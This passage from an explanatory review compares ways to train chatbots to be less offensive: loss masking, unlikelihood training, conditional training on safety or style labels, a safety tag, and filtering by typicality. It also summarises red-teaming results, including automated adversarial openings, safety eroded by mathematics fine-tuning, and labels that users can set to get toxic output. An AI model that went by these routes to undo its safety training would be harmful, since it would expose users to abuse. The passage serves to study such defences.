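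Masking improved recognition more than ordinary training did, even though it gives the model less to learn from. This may be because the masked model uses toxic words only to predict harmless ones, so training focuses on what those words imply for the rest of the text. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

A second experiment is relevant to the worry that models repeat insults from the user's message. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk. Before fine-tuning, the model used a name in 57.5% of its answers, mostly by copying it from the question. The rate was 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 4.1% with loss masking and 1.5% with unlikelihood. The masked model learned to write "she" or "he" instead, although its training did not penalise it for using a name. It answered 20.8% of questions fully correctly, compared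 with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% before fine-tuning.

Insults would be harder to suppress in this way, because there is no fixed list of them and no simple substitute like a pronoun.

### The cost of false alarms

If a harmless sentence is flagged by mistake, loss masking only prevents the model from learning from it, while unlikelihood training makes the model less likely to produce it. In the earlier example of a million utterances, 60% of the flagged ones were harmless. Masking all the flagged utterances would exclude only 5% of the harmless ones from the loss, but applying the unlikelihood loss to them would train the model to avoid more harmless utterances than offensive ones.

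The unlikelihood loss makes this worse because it pushes down hardest on the tokens the model finds most likely. For each flagged token, the gradient on the raw score, which the model converts into a probability, is equal to the token's current probability. If the model gives a slur a probability of 0.001 and the word "you" in the same flagged sentence a probability of 0.6, the gradient is 0.001 for the slur and 0.6 for "you". Wang and colleagues labelled whole sentences, so most of the tokens they penalised were probably ordinary words.

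Their results fit this explanation. When they applied unlikelihood to the "possibly toxic" sentences as well, the model got slightly worse, so they restricted it to sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99. Even then, the model predicted harmless Reddit text worse than any other model trained on Reddit. All the models predicted OLMo's usual kind of text equally well, which suggests that unlikelihood had discouraged Reddit's general style as well as its insults. Labelling individual words would probably help when particular words make a sentence offensive.

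In experiments with computer code that contained personal data or odd coding habits, *Surprise Masking* (2026) found that models generally became less useful as more harmless tokens were masked. A labelled sample of similar text predicted the amount of harmless masking very accurately, so a developer can estimate the loss of usefulness before training. Missed offences are a problem for every method in this section, because the model trains on an unflagged insult as it would on any other text.

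*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains on all the text with the ordinary loss, without labelling the tokens. It adds a penalty when a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, detects toxicity. This could be useful for learning from unfiltered social media posts. But the penalty discourages the internal patterns that distinguish toxic text, which might make the model worse at recognising it.

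### What the masked text still teaches

Loss masking doesn't teach a model how to respond to abuse. It works best when decent replies follow the bad ones, and on Reddit they often don't. If someone answers a masked insult with "I know, right?" and the classifier doesn't flag that answer, the model learns to agree with the insult. A developer could combine masking with replacement by masking the recorded insult and adding a second copy of the conversation that ends with a better reply.

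Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, measured how much harm bad text can do as context alone. They replaced about 10% of the words in a training corpus with wrong words that fitted what came before. Because they knew which words were wrong, they could mask the loss on exactly those words, but this repaired none of the damage to the models' predictions. One model did slightly worse with masking, and the other did about the same. The wrong words did more harm as context than as targets, and masking leaves the context unchanged.

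Real insults should do less harm than the replacement words when they are kept as context but left out of the loss. The replacement words didn't fit the text that followed, whereas a real insult shapes the replies to it, so the model can learn something true from the sequence. Yuan and colleagues also measured general prediction, not offensiveness. Still, their experiment shows that a token can influence the model even when its loss is removed.

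Masked knowledge is also easier to restore than removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical text to measure how quickly the models could catch up with an unfiltered one. The model trained with token removal needed roughly four times as much text as the one trained with loss masking. That is a serious weakness for a developer trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. It matters less for rudeness, because the developer wants the model to understand insults, but someone who downloaded a masked model could probably make it abusive with less effort than one trained with removal.

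None of these studies tested loss masking or unlikelihood training on a chatbot facing hostile users. Wang and colleagues' model was tiny by 2026 standards and was trained on toxic text only at the very end of pretraining. They suggest training a model with the method from the start and testing whether it resists attempts to get around its safety training.

Yuan and colleagues had more success when they kept the ordinary loss and added an input signal marking each wrong word as unreliable. This repaired about 40% of the damage, because the model could use the signal when predicting the words that followed. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, go further and argue that a model should learn to produce the harmful answer, but only after a special marker. In their experiments on hazardous biology, a model trained only to refuse turned down 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while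 one that had also learned to give the hazardous answers after the marker turned down 33.

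## Conditioning on an offensiveness score

Lee and colleagues used their marker for conditional training, in which a model learns to produce both good and bad text, with a label in the input to distinguish them. In theory, giving the model the label for good text should have the same effect as deleting the bad replies from its training data. In experiments, labels have worked about as well as filtering, and sometimes better, when models trained on them throughout pretraining, but they have had much less effect when developers added them during fine-tuning.

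### How conditional training works

The developer scores every reply in the training data, usually with a classifier, and chooses a threshold. Replies that score above the threshold get the label Unsafe, and the rest get Safe. The model then trains on each reply in the ordinary way, except that its input contains the label as well as the context:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here x is the context, y is the reply and c is the reply's label. Training makes insulting replies more likely when Unsafe is added to the context, and polite replies more likely when Safe is added. When the chatbot is in use, the system adds Safe to every context, so the model writes the kind of reply that followed Safe in training.

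Xu and colleagues put one label after the conversation so far, to cover the whole reply. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, worked with general web text and put a label before every sentence, which they found worked much better than one label per document. A long, mostly polite document can contain a single insult, so one label for the whole document is bound to be wrong for some sentences.

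Their model also learned to predict the labels, which counted towards the loss like any other token. It could therefore have generated the label for bad text in the middle of an answer and continued with bad text. To prevent this, they set the probability of both labels to zero during generation. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes a compromise in which the model learned to predict labels for about 3.8 trillion tokens before the developers masked the loss on them. The labels it lists are each training text's content type, language, domain and source, but not its offensiveness.

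### Why labelling and filtering should give the same replies

Let p(y | x) be how often the reply y follows the context x in the training data, and let p(Safe | x, y) be the chance that the classifier passes that reply. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the reply when the label is Safe:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{Safe}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(\text{Safe} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{Safe} \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the share of all replies to x that pass, so it is the same for every reply. This means that

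$$p(y \mid x, \text{Safe}) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(\text{Safe} \mid x, y)$$

The formula multiplies each reply's ordinary probability by its chance of passing, and the denominator scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a context has three possible replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the classifier flags only the first. With the label Safe, their probabilities become 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

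Filtering leads to the same numbers. If the developer deletes the first reply, the other two make up 60% and 40% of what remains, and a model that fits the remaining data perfectly will produce them at those rates. Korbak (2024) argues in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that alignment in general can work this way, with a pretrained model supplying the starting probabilities and the developer conditioning them on evidence about what people prefer.

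The examples labelled Safe are exactly the ones a filter would keep, so a model trained with labels gets the filtered dataset plus everything the filter would have removed. Any difference between its safe replies and those of a model trained only on the filtered data must come from that extra material. The extra material could help, because the same weights produce both kinds of reply and even an insult contains some grammar and general knowledge. It could also do harm if the model doesn't separate the labels properly and unsafe style appears in replies labelled Safe.

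This equivalence holds only if the filter and the label apply the same score and threshold to the same text. Published comparisons rarely meet that condition. For example, Xu and colleagues labelled each reply by whether the reply itself was safe, but their utterance filter also dropped civil replies to hostile messages.

### Why the label weakens in hostile conversations

The classifier from the earlier example catches 80% of offensive replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 50 of 1,000 replies to a friendly message are offensive, the classifier misses 10 of them and passes about 902 of the 950 harmless ones, so 1.1% of the replies labelled Safe are offensive. If 600 of 1,000 replies to a hostile message are offensive, it labels 120 offensive replies and 380 harmless ones Safe, so 24% of the replies with that label are offensive.

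| Offensive share of all replies to the context | Offensive share with Safe | Offensive share with Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 46% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 60% | 24% | 96% |

A model that learned its labels perfectly would reproduce these rates. In every row, the Safe label divides the odds of an offensive reply by 4.75, but the odds are so high in hostile conversations that many offensive replies remain. Filtering with the same classifier would leave the same share of offensive replies.

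The real figure for hostile conversations is probably worse than 24%. The calculation assumes that the classifier is equally accurate everywhere, but many offensive replies to hostile comments simply agree with them, and classifiers often miss those.

### Safe, Unsafe and Calm chatbots

Xu and colleagues tested labels on 400-million-parameter models that they trained from scratch on Reddit. One set of labels was Safe and Unsafe, and another came from a classifier that sorts text into 215 styles, such as calm, formal and cruel. They had the models reply to Reddit conversations and counted how many replies a safety classifier flagged.

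| Label supplied | Replies flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Safe | 6.1% |
| Unsafe | 74.4% |
| Calm | 3.8% |
| Cheerful | 4.9% |
| Relaxed | 13.0% |
| Hostile | 81.4% |
| Cruel | 85.9% |

The models had clearly learned to distinguish the labels. The rates for Safe, Unsafe and no label are also consistent with each other. If an unlabelled model behaves like a mixture of the two modes, about 15% of its replies would have to come from the Unsafe mode to give 16.1% overall. That 15% is very close to the share of human Reddit replies that the classifier flagged.

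A model trained on the same data filtered by utterance was offensive 5.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the labelled model with the Safe label, a difference that could easily be chance. Training on the 30% of examples that the filter removed made no measurable difference to how often the labelled model was offensive.

Calm did better than Safe, probably because it is a narrower label. Safe covers everything the classifier passed, including sarcasm and borderline remarks, while few offensive replies sound calm. Relaxed did much worse than the other positive styles, presumably because people swear more when they are relaxed. A word from a list of offensive terms appeared in 9.3% of the relaxed replies, compared with 4.2% of replies generated without a label.

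However, the Calm label did not help in the adversarial test. Human judges accepted 60.0% of the calm model's replies and 62.2% of the unlabelled model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 180 dialogues. The Hostile label lowered acceptance to 21.1%. If Calm had reduced the odds of a bad reply by a factor of 4.75, as in the example above, only about 11% of the calm model's replies would have been unacceptable, instead of 40%.

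The likely reason is that a calm reply can still be offensive, such as DialoGPT's "They are gross", about old people. A safety label from a classifier that reads the whole conversation might do better, but Xu and colleagues didn't run the adversarial test on the Safe label. They called their results on control inconclusive.

Fine-tuning the full-sized BlenderBot with the Safe and Unsafe labels reduced the share of flagged replies to Reddit conversations only from 10.0% to 8.0%. In friendlier conversations between crowdworkers, the share fell from 1.8% to 0.5%. The drop on Reddit may have been small because the fine-tuning data contained too few unsafe replies for the model to learn the contrast. In one of BlenderBot's usual fine-tuning sets, the classifier flagged only 3.9% of the human-written replies.

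Labels for gendered words worked better than labels for offensiveness. To reduce gender bias, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot with labels recording whether a reply contained words such as "he" or "woman". When they asked for replies without gendered words, flagged replies to Reddit conversations fell to 5.3%. They note that offensive remarks about women are especially likely to contain gendered words or swearing, so avoiding gendered words may also avoid some insults. But the labels made almost no difference under attack, where 55.6% of replies were acceptable, compared with 55.0% for the original BlenderBot.

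### Controlling agreement as well as offence

Because so many offensive replies express agreement, Baheti and colleagues tried controlling both offensiveness and stance. They ran their classifiers over 5 million Reddit threads and kept only confident judgements, which left about 250,000 threads for each type of control. Replies could be labelled safe or offensive, and neutral or agreeing. The researchers left out replies that disagreed, which would have been the most useful examples of how to answer abuse, because there were only about 10,000.

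They fine-tuned two versions of DialoGPT on these threads. One was trained on all the replies with their labels and was given the good labels when generating. The other was trained only on replies with the good labels, which amounts to filtering. They tested the models on 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment and used the same classifiers to judge the replies.

| Fine-tuning | Offensive replies | Replies that agree |
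|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.8% |
| All replies, with Safe requested | 29.6% | 22.4% |
| All replies, with Neutral requested | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| All replies, with both requested | 20.6% | 11.4% |
| Safe replies only | 16.0% | 18.4% |
| Safe and neutral replies only | 18.2% | 9.0% |

Fine-tuning only on safe replies nearly halved the offensive ones, while requesting Safe from the labelled model did not reduce them, although in theory the two methods should match. With the Safe label, the share of replies containing profanity even rose from 5.6% to 9.4%. DialoGPT's original training data excluded threads with offensive phrases, but the labelled version was also trained on about 100,000 offensive replies. It evidently reproduced some of what it learned from them even when given the Safe label.

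The comparison with the Neutral label isn't fair, although that label looks much more successful. For that model, Baheti and colleagues used only threads in which every comment was safe, so it benefited from a filter as well as a label.

Two people then judged replies to 250 of the threads. They found 26.0% of the original DialoGPT's replies offensive, compared with 22.8% when the model was conditioned on both good labels and 18.4% when it was fine-tuned only on safe and neutral replies. The difference between labelling and selecting replies could be due to chance. BlenderBot was the least offensive model compared, at 13.6%, but it agreed with the offensive comment most often, in 26.0% of its replies.

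### Labels throughout pretraining

Fine-tuning gives a model relatively little time to learn what a label means. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) used labels from the start. They divided web pages, books and other text into samples of 2,000 tokens, scored each sample with Perspective, and trained models of up to 8.3 billion parameters.

The researchers compared two kinds of label. MEDA puts a number at the start of a sample, such as "toxicity: 0.1". INST puts a sentence there, such as "This is a non-toxic post." MEDA's number has only two possible values, although the paper describes it as a raw score. Labelled samples with a Perspective score below 0.1 got "0.1", and those scoring 0.5 or more got "0.5". Samples in between got no label, and the researchers also left some of the others unlabelled at random so that the models would see ordinary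 text too.

The test used 25 continuations of each opening from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, for models with 357 million parameters.

| Training | No label at generation | Non-toxic label at generation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | Not applicable |
| Filtering | 29% | Not applicable |
| MEDA | 31% | 18% |
| INST | 33% | 15% |

Most of the improvement depended on supplying the label at generation time. Without it, both labelled models were more toxic than the filtered one. The largest models showed the same pattern, with toxicity rates of 35% for ordinary training, 28% for filtering, 30% for INST without the label at generation time and 11% for INST with it.

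INST's advantage over MEDA seems to have little to do with its wording. INST labelled 90% of the samples scoring below 0.1, while MEDA labelled only half of them. When Prabhumoye and colleagues raised MEDA's share to 90%, its rate fell to 14%, about the same as INST's.

The comparison with filtering also favours the labels. The filter removed samples scoring 0.5 or more, just 4% of the corpus, and the researchers replaced them with cleaner ones. The non-toxic label stood for scores below 0.1, a much stricter limit than the filter's. Stricter filters did better, with a rate of 25% at a threshold of 0.4 and 23% at 0.35. Nobody tested a filter at 0.1, the threshold that should match the label.

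The practical reason is that only about 35% of the corpus scored below 0.1, so a filter at that threshold would have deleted nearly two thirds of it. A label can be that strict without deleting anything, which may be its greatest advantage. If a very strict threshold caught 99% of offensive replies but also flagged half of the harmless ones, only 2.9% of the replies labelled Safe would be offensive, compared with 24% before, even in the hostile conversation where 60% of replies are offensive. A filter at this threshold would delete half the harmless replies, while a label would only move them into the other category.

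Keeping the toxic samples didn't clearly make the models better at recognising offence. On four tests of detecting social bias, where guessing scores 50, the largest models averaged 54.7 after ordinary training, 61.0 after filtering and 61.7 with INST.

### A comparison of five methods

Korbak and colleagues ran a broader comparison on smaller models, each with 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They scored each sentence with Detoxify, then pretrained one model with the ordinary loss and one with each of five other methods.

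Conditional training labelled a sentence good only if its toxicity score was below about 0.0006, a very strict threshold. Leaving 1% of sentences unlabelled slightly improved the model's general ability. Filtering removed whole documents with a high average score, and the model trained on the remaining documents more than once to reach the same number of tokens. The third method was the unlikelihood loss. The other two methods gave toxic sentences less weight in the loss, and one of them also adjusted for the score the model predicted.

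The ordinary model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Conditional training reduced this to 0.0011, a fall of about 92%. Filtering gave the second-largest reduction, and the two weighting methods helped only slightly. In the simpler one, a sentence's weight was e to the power of minus its toxicity score, so even the most toxic sentence counted 37% as much as a harmless one.

Conditional training did the least damage to the model's other abilities. It slightly beat ordinary training at guessing the last word of a passage, where the other methods lost accuracy. After further training on language-understanding tasks, it was also closest to the ordinary model, followed by filtering. This is some of the better evidence that labelled bad text can be worth keeping. But filtering removed whole documents that conditional training kept, so part of the benefit may come from having more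 varied text.

Across many samples, the conditional model used a somewhat narrower range of words than the ordinary model, but it did not repeat itself noticeably more within a sample.

To test the models under attack, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, write sentence openings likely to lead to something offensive. Over ten rounds, the most successful openings from each round were the most likely to be used as examples in the next. The best openings against the ordinary model were strings of abuse, and its continuations had an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with a highest average of 0.16 for the conditional model.

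Unlikelihood training was the most robust, with a worst average of 0.008, but it left the model with very low accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage. It penalised sentences with a toxicity score above about 0.0008, so the model was probably learning to avoid a great deal of ordinary language. None of the methods stopped the attacks from improving, and the improvement showed no clear sign of levelling off after ten rounds.

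These results are far more encouraging than those from Xu and colleagues' adversarial test, but they came from a test that was easier in some ways. The models completed sentences instead of holding a conversation. Detoxify also supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so offence that it can't detect, such as "I know, right?", would have gone unnoticed.

Korbak and colleagues also tested introducing the labels late. They switched the ordinary model to conditional training after 50% or 90% of its training, for another 1.6 billion or 300 million tokens respectively. Both versions ended up more toxic than the model trained with labels throughout, and the one with less labelled training was worse. Introducing the labels made the model noticeably worse for about the first 100 million tokens, before it recovered. A short fine-tuning run may therefore end before the labels have much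 effect, which could partly explain the weak results with BlenderBot and DialoGPT.

Labelling all the training data may not be necessary. Korbak and colleagues point to later work on PaLM 2, a Google model, that got good results on toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### Using the label as a warning

A model that has learned both labels can also estimate which one fits a reply. Suppose 15% of replies to a context are Unsafe, and the model gives a certain reply a probability of 0.02 with the label Unsafe and 0.001 with Safe. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the reply is Unsafe is

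$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.02}{0.15 \times 0.02 + 0.85 \times 0.001} \approx 0.78$$

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) used a more direct version of this idea in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random points in harmful training text, so that the tags made up 5% of its length, and never put it in safe text. The model learned to predict the tag, so a high probability of the tag indicates that the text may be unsafe. At each step of generation, the system considers several continuations, discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next, and chooses among the rest.

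Besides adding the tag to the training data, the researchers had language models rewrite unsafe pages with explanations of the harm, turn harmful text into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and write moral lessons based on it. They then gave every model the same kind of safety training, after which nearly all attacks failed. They attacked the models again after fine-tuning them on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken safety training.

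| Pretraining data | Attacks that succeeded after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus the tag | About 8% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model slightly easier to attack, which Maini and colleagues explain with the same reasoning that Xu and colleagues used to object to filtering. Adding the tag to the other changes then cut the rate of successful attacks by more than half. When they pretrained a model in the standard way and added the tag only in the later safety training, about 30% of attacks succeeded. This again suggests that starting early is better, but this model apparently also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, so the timing of the tag can't explain the whole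 difference.

The attacks were requests for help with things like hacking, fraud and violence. Refusing those is a different skill from answering an insult politely, and the study doesn't show how the tag would affect ordinary rudeness.

### Who controls the label

Conditional training deliberately keeps the model's ability to be offensive. With the label Unsafe, nearly three quarters of the replies from Xu and colleagues' model were flagged, and Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who supplies their toxic label will get toxic text. A company that runs its own chatbot can add the Safe label and stop users from entering labels, but if it releases the model for download, it can't control which label people choose. INST has a further weakness because its labels are ordinary English sentences that any user could type.

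Leaving the label out is a more mundane risk. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain what happens with a formula that, for two labels, becomes

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{Safe})\, p(\text{Safe} \mid x) + p(y \mid x, \text{Unsafe})\, p(\text{Unsafe} \mid x)$$

Without a label, the model has to infer from the context which kind of text it is continuing, so the person writing the context controls the choice. A few insults make Unsafe the more likely label, and the model answers as if it had been given that label. A model trained with labels but run without one should therefore be no safer than an ordinary model, and the experiments roughly agree. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters trained with labels for text quality performed about as well as ordinarily trained models when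 given no label.

Castillo and colleagues instead keep the labels out of the text. Their 3-billion-parameter model has a separate network that reads the labels and passes information to the part that writes. Nothing the user types can change this network's output. To make the model rely on that output, they spliced together pieces of different training documents, so that the preceding text was a poor guide to what came next. The model resisted adversarial prompts better than similar-sized open models steered with instructions or by altering their internal activity. However, someone who has the whole model can still change the labels directly.

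Labels also commit the developer to a definition of offensiveness before pretraining begins, and correcting a wrong definition means training again. Castillo and colleagues reduce this problem by using 844 labels for many different features of the text, derived from the internal activity of a Google model. A developer can later combine these labels to describe something new.

### Scores with more than two levels

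Nyberg and colleagues suggested using the score itself as a label, but there is very little evidence on whether a model can do this. Prabhumoye and colleagues tried a version of MEDA with real Perspective scores to two decimal places, and it reduced the chance of toxic output by only 7%, compared with 36% for the version with two values. As before, only samples scoring below 0.1 or at least 0.5 got a label, which left about 60 possible labels. About 50 of these covered the roughly 4% of samples that scored 0.5 or more, so many were probably rare. Perspective also may not be accurate enough for the difference between 0.66 and 0.67 to mean much.

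Fine scales have worked for other purposes. Cui and colleagues successfully used five levels of quality. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed quality scores helped models learn faster during pretraining, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference. *LACON* (2026) describes an image generator trained on unfiltered pictures with scores for qualities such as brightness and clarity. The generator's output changed smoothly as the requested scores changed. These qualities are easier to measure than offensiveness, and the researchers had far more examples than a typical dialogue project has.

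For the game robot, the average of five ratings from 1 to 5 can take 21 values. The 1,512 lines would average 72 per value, but the most offensive values would have far fewer because most of the lines were mild. Two or three broad levels would be more realistic, with boundaries placed so that each level has a few hundred lines.

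## Filtering and conditioning on typicality

Nyberg and colleagues proposed using typicality scores in the same two ways as offensiveness scores, by removing lines that scored badly or by putting the score in the model's input. However, neither high nor low typicality is clearly better. Replies that almost nobody would expect are usually irrelevant or nonsensical, while replies that everybody would expect, such as "I don't know", fit nearly any conversation and add nothing to it. The best score is probably somewhere in the middle. Experiments with filters and labels support this, although most measured something close to typicality rather than typicality itself.

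### Typical here or typical everywhere

A rater might call a reply typical because it suits this situation or because it suits every situation. Two probabilities can distinguish these cases: p(y | x), how often the reply y follows the context x, and p(y), how often y occurs across all contexts.

Suppose someone asks the way to the station. "I don't know" might make up 2% of replies to that question and 1% of all replies, so the question makes it only twice as likely. "Take the number 12 bus" might make up 0.5% of replies to the question but 0.001% of all replies, so the question makes it 500 times as likely. Bayes' theorem gives another way to write this ratio:

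$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} = \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}$$

The term p(x | y) on the right is the probability of guessing the context from the reply alone. Since p(x) is the same for every reply to the question, ranking replies by p(x | y) gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio. A person could roughly guess the question after overhearing only "Take the number 12 bus", but not after overhearing only "I don't know".

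### Removing bland replies

DialoGPT's filter for dull replies dropped a reply if 90% of its three-word sequences occurred more than 1,000 times in the data. This removed about 1% of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model without the filter, so its effect on the model is unknown.

The DialoGPT paper tested a way of avoiding bland replies at generation time. It trained a second model in reverse, to predict the context from the reply. DialoGPT wrote 16 candidate replies, and the system chose the one from which the reverse model could best predict the context. On 2,000 Reddit contexts, human judges preferred the chosen replies to ordinary DialoGPT replies by 54% to 41% for informativeness and by 52% to 40% for relevance. The chosen replies were also longer, averaging about 17 words compared with 12, which may explain some of the preference.

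The judges even preferred these replies to replies written by people, by 50% to 46% for informativeness and 48% to 43% for relevance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the human replies were erratic or relied on internet memes that the judges didn't know. A reply can therefore get a lower rating for being too unusual as well as for being too bland.

Using reinforcement learning to push DialoGPT further towards making its contexts easy to predict failed, because the model learned to repeat the user's message. Repetition makes the context perfectly predictable but is useless as conversation.

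A filter can also measure how many different contexts a reply follows. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, calculated the entropy of each reply t over the utterances sᵢ that came before it:

$$H(t) = -\sum_i p(s_i \mid t) \log_2 p(s_i \mid t)$$

A reply has an entropy of 0 bits if it always follows the same utterance, and 3 bits if it appears once after each of eight different utterances. In DailyDialog, a collection of about 90,000 utterances from everyday conversations, about 87% had an entropy of 0. The researchers removed exchanges whose reply had an entropy above 1 bit, which was 7% of the data. They also tried removing exchanges whose first utterance had many different replies, but this generally helped less. A good question, such as "What did you do today?", can also have many different replies.

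The model trained without the high-entropy replies beat the unfiltered model on 16 of 17 automatic measures, and its average reply grew from 8.6 to 10.9 words. Csaky and colleagues left human evaluation for later, and the automatic measures are a weak substitute because, on a Twitter dataset, replies picked at random from the training data outscored the trained models on several of them.

### Removing replies that don't follow

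Replies with no connection to what came before are at the other end of the scale. Corpora built from film subtitles contain many of them, because each line is treated as a reply to the previous one, even when the scene has changed. Akama, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness*, had people rate a sample of these pairs of subtitle lines, and only about half of the ratings were favourable. In one bad pair, "You're gonna get us assimilated" is followed by "Switch to a garlic shampoo."

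Their filter adds two scores, scaled so that each has the same average across the corpus. Connectivity measures whether the two lines in a pair contain phrases that often occur together in an exchange, such as "why" and "because". Relatedness measures whether the lines are about similar things, by comparing averages of numerical representations of their words. The researchers kept the best-scoring half of 79 million pairs, trained a model on it, and had people judge its replies to 100 test lines. They also trained models on halves of the corpus chosen by other methods, including two versions of Csaky and colleagues' filter.

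| Training data | Acceptable replies | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 62% | 8.4 |
| Best half by both scores | 85% | 7.1 |
| Best half by connectivity | 81% | 7.3 |
| Best half by relatedness | 80% | 7.9 |
| Half with the lowest-entropy first lines | 75% | 8.0 |
| Half with the lowest-entropy replies | 35% | 18.3 |

The improvement from 62% to 85% is too large to be chance, even with only 100 test lines, but the differences among the two scores and their combination could be.

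The filter also made the model less bland, although that wasn't its purpose. The filtered model's replies contained 345 different words, compared with 127 without filtering. Given "Because we want to keep him safe", the unfiltered model said it didn't know what the other person was talking about, while the filtered one answered, "We need to get him out of here." A likely reason is that if half of a model's training replies are unrelated to their contexts, a phrase that is common everywhere is often the safest prediction.

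The result for low-entropy replies shows that a filter against blandness can go badly wrong when it removes too much. Csaky and colleagues removed 7% of their data with this rule, whereas Akama and colleagues removed half. Short, common replies tend to have high entropy, so the larger cut probably deleted much ordinary conversation, and the model's replies became more than twice as long. In a Japanese experiment that removed only about 10% of the pairs, the same rule gave 66% acceptable replies, compared with 61% without filtering. That difference could be due to chance, but the smaller cut showed no sign of the damage that the larger one did in English.

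Akama and colleagues' own filter also removes good material. Of 200 English pairs that people rated, 77 scored at least 4 out of 5, and 27 of those were in the half that the filter would remove. One was "What happened to your hand?" followed by "Just a scratch." A developer with 79 million pairs would still have enough data after losing a third of the good ones, but Nyberg and colleagues, who had 1,512 lines, would not.

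### Asking for more or less specific replies

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller et al., 2019) describes an attempt to control how specific a chatbot's replies were, how often it repeated itself, how closely it responded to the other person's last message, and how many questions it asked. The researchers trained a model that was small even for its time on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which crowdworkers play invented characters.

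They measured specificity by how rare a reply's words were, on a scale from 0 to 1. For conditional training, they sorted the training replies into ten equal groups by average word rarity and gave the model the group number as a label. The other method, weighted decoding, leaves training alone and changes the score of each possible next word w during generation:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log p(w \mid \text{context and reply so far}) + \lambda \, r(w)$$

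Here r(w) is the word's rarity and λ is a weight the developer chooses. With a weight of 4, a word with a rarity of 0.5 gains 2 points, which multiplies its probability by about 7 relative to a word with a rarity of 0. With a weight of 8, the factor is about 55, which is enough to make rare words appear where they make no sense.

More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns and rated it from 1 to 4. All the chatbots in the table also had a control against repetition, which had improved ratings on its own.

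| Weight on rare words | Average rarity | Enjoyable to talk to | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 2.43 | 3.33 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 2.78 | 3.56 |
| None | 0.18 | 2.89 | 3.68 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.96 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.91 |
| Human conversation | 0.21 | 3.31 | 3.84 |

People enjoyed the conversations most when the chatbot's words were about as rare as the words humans use. The difference in enjoyment between a weight of 4 and no weight is small enough to be due to chance, but the drops at both extremes are too large for that. In one example, someone mentions studying law. With a weight of −5 the chatbot replies "Oh", with a weight of 3 it asks how long they have been studying, and with a weight of 10 it produces gibberish.

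When crowdworkers compared two conversations directly, 75.5% found the chatbot with a weight of 4 more interesting than the one with no weight, and 84.1% preferred the chatbot with a weight of 6. But the weight of 6 also made the chatbot less coherent, so a developer who tuned the weight only to make a chatbot interesting would probably set it too high.

Labels had a milder effect, moving average rarity only between 0.15 and 0.25. Enjoyment stayed between 2.78 and 3.00 with no clear pattern. The most specific labels still produced sensible replies to the law student, such as "That sounds like a rewarding career!" Labels controlled question-asking very well, varying the share of replies that contained a question from 1.4% to 97.7%. They failed to control repetition because the training data contained too few repetitive replies to learn from.

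Labels also failed to control how related a reply was to its context. See and colleagues concluded that their model could learn simple properties of a reply, such as whether it contains a question mark, but not how the reply relates to what came before. Weighted decoding did make replies more related, but people didn't enjoy them more. The enjoyment score was 3.01 with no weight on relatedness, 2.88 with a weight of 5 and 2.10 with a weight of 13. When asked about going for coffee, a chatbot with a high weight listed espresso, latte and tea. The researchers had expected the weight of 5 to do well because they had preferred it when they checked 100 examples themselves.

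Specificity is only a rough opposite of typicality. The robot quizmaster's misplaced "That's right" was untypical despite its common words, and clear directions to the station can be both specific and typical. A typicality label would describe how a reply relates to its situation, and See and colleagues' model could not learn that kind of relation. This may no longer be an obstacle, because modern models are much better at using context. Nyberg and colleagues only proposed putting crowd typicality scores in the input, so the closest evidence comes from specificity labels.

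If a developer did try this with the game robot, requesting the highest typicality score might be a mistake. The human-written lines averaged 3.4 out of 5 for typicality, so requesting a 5 would mean asking for lines more ordinary than people usually write. A safer approach would be to generate lines at several levels and let raters choose between them.

### From typicality to general quality

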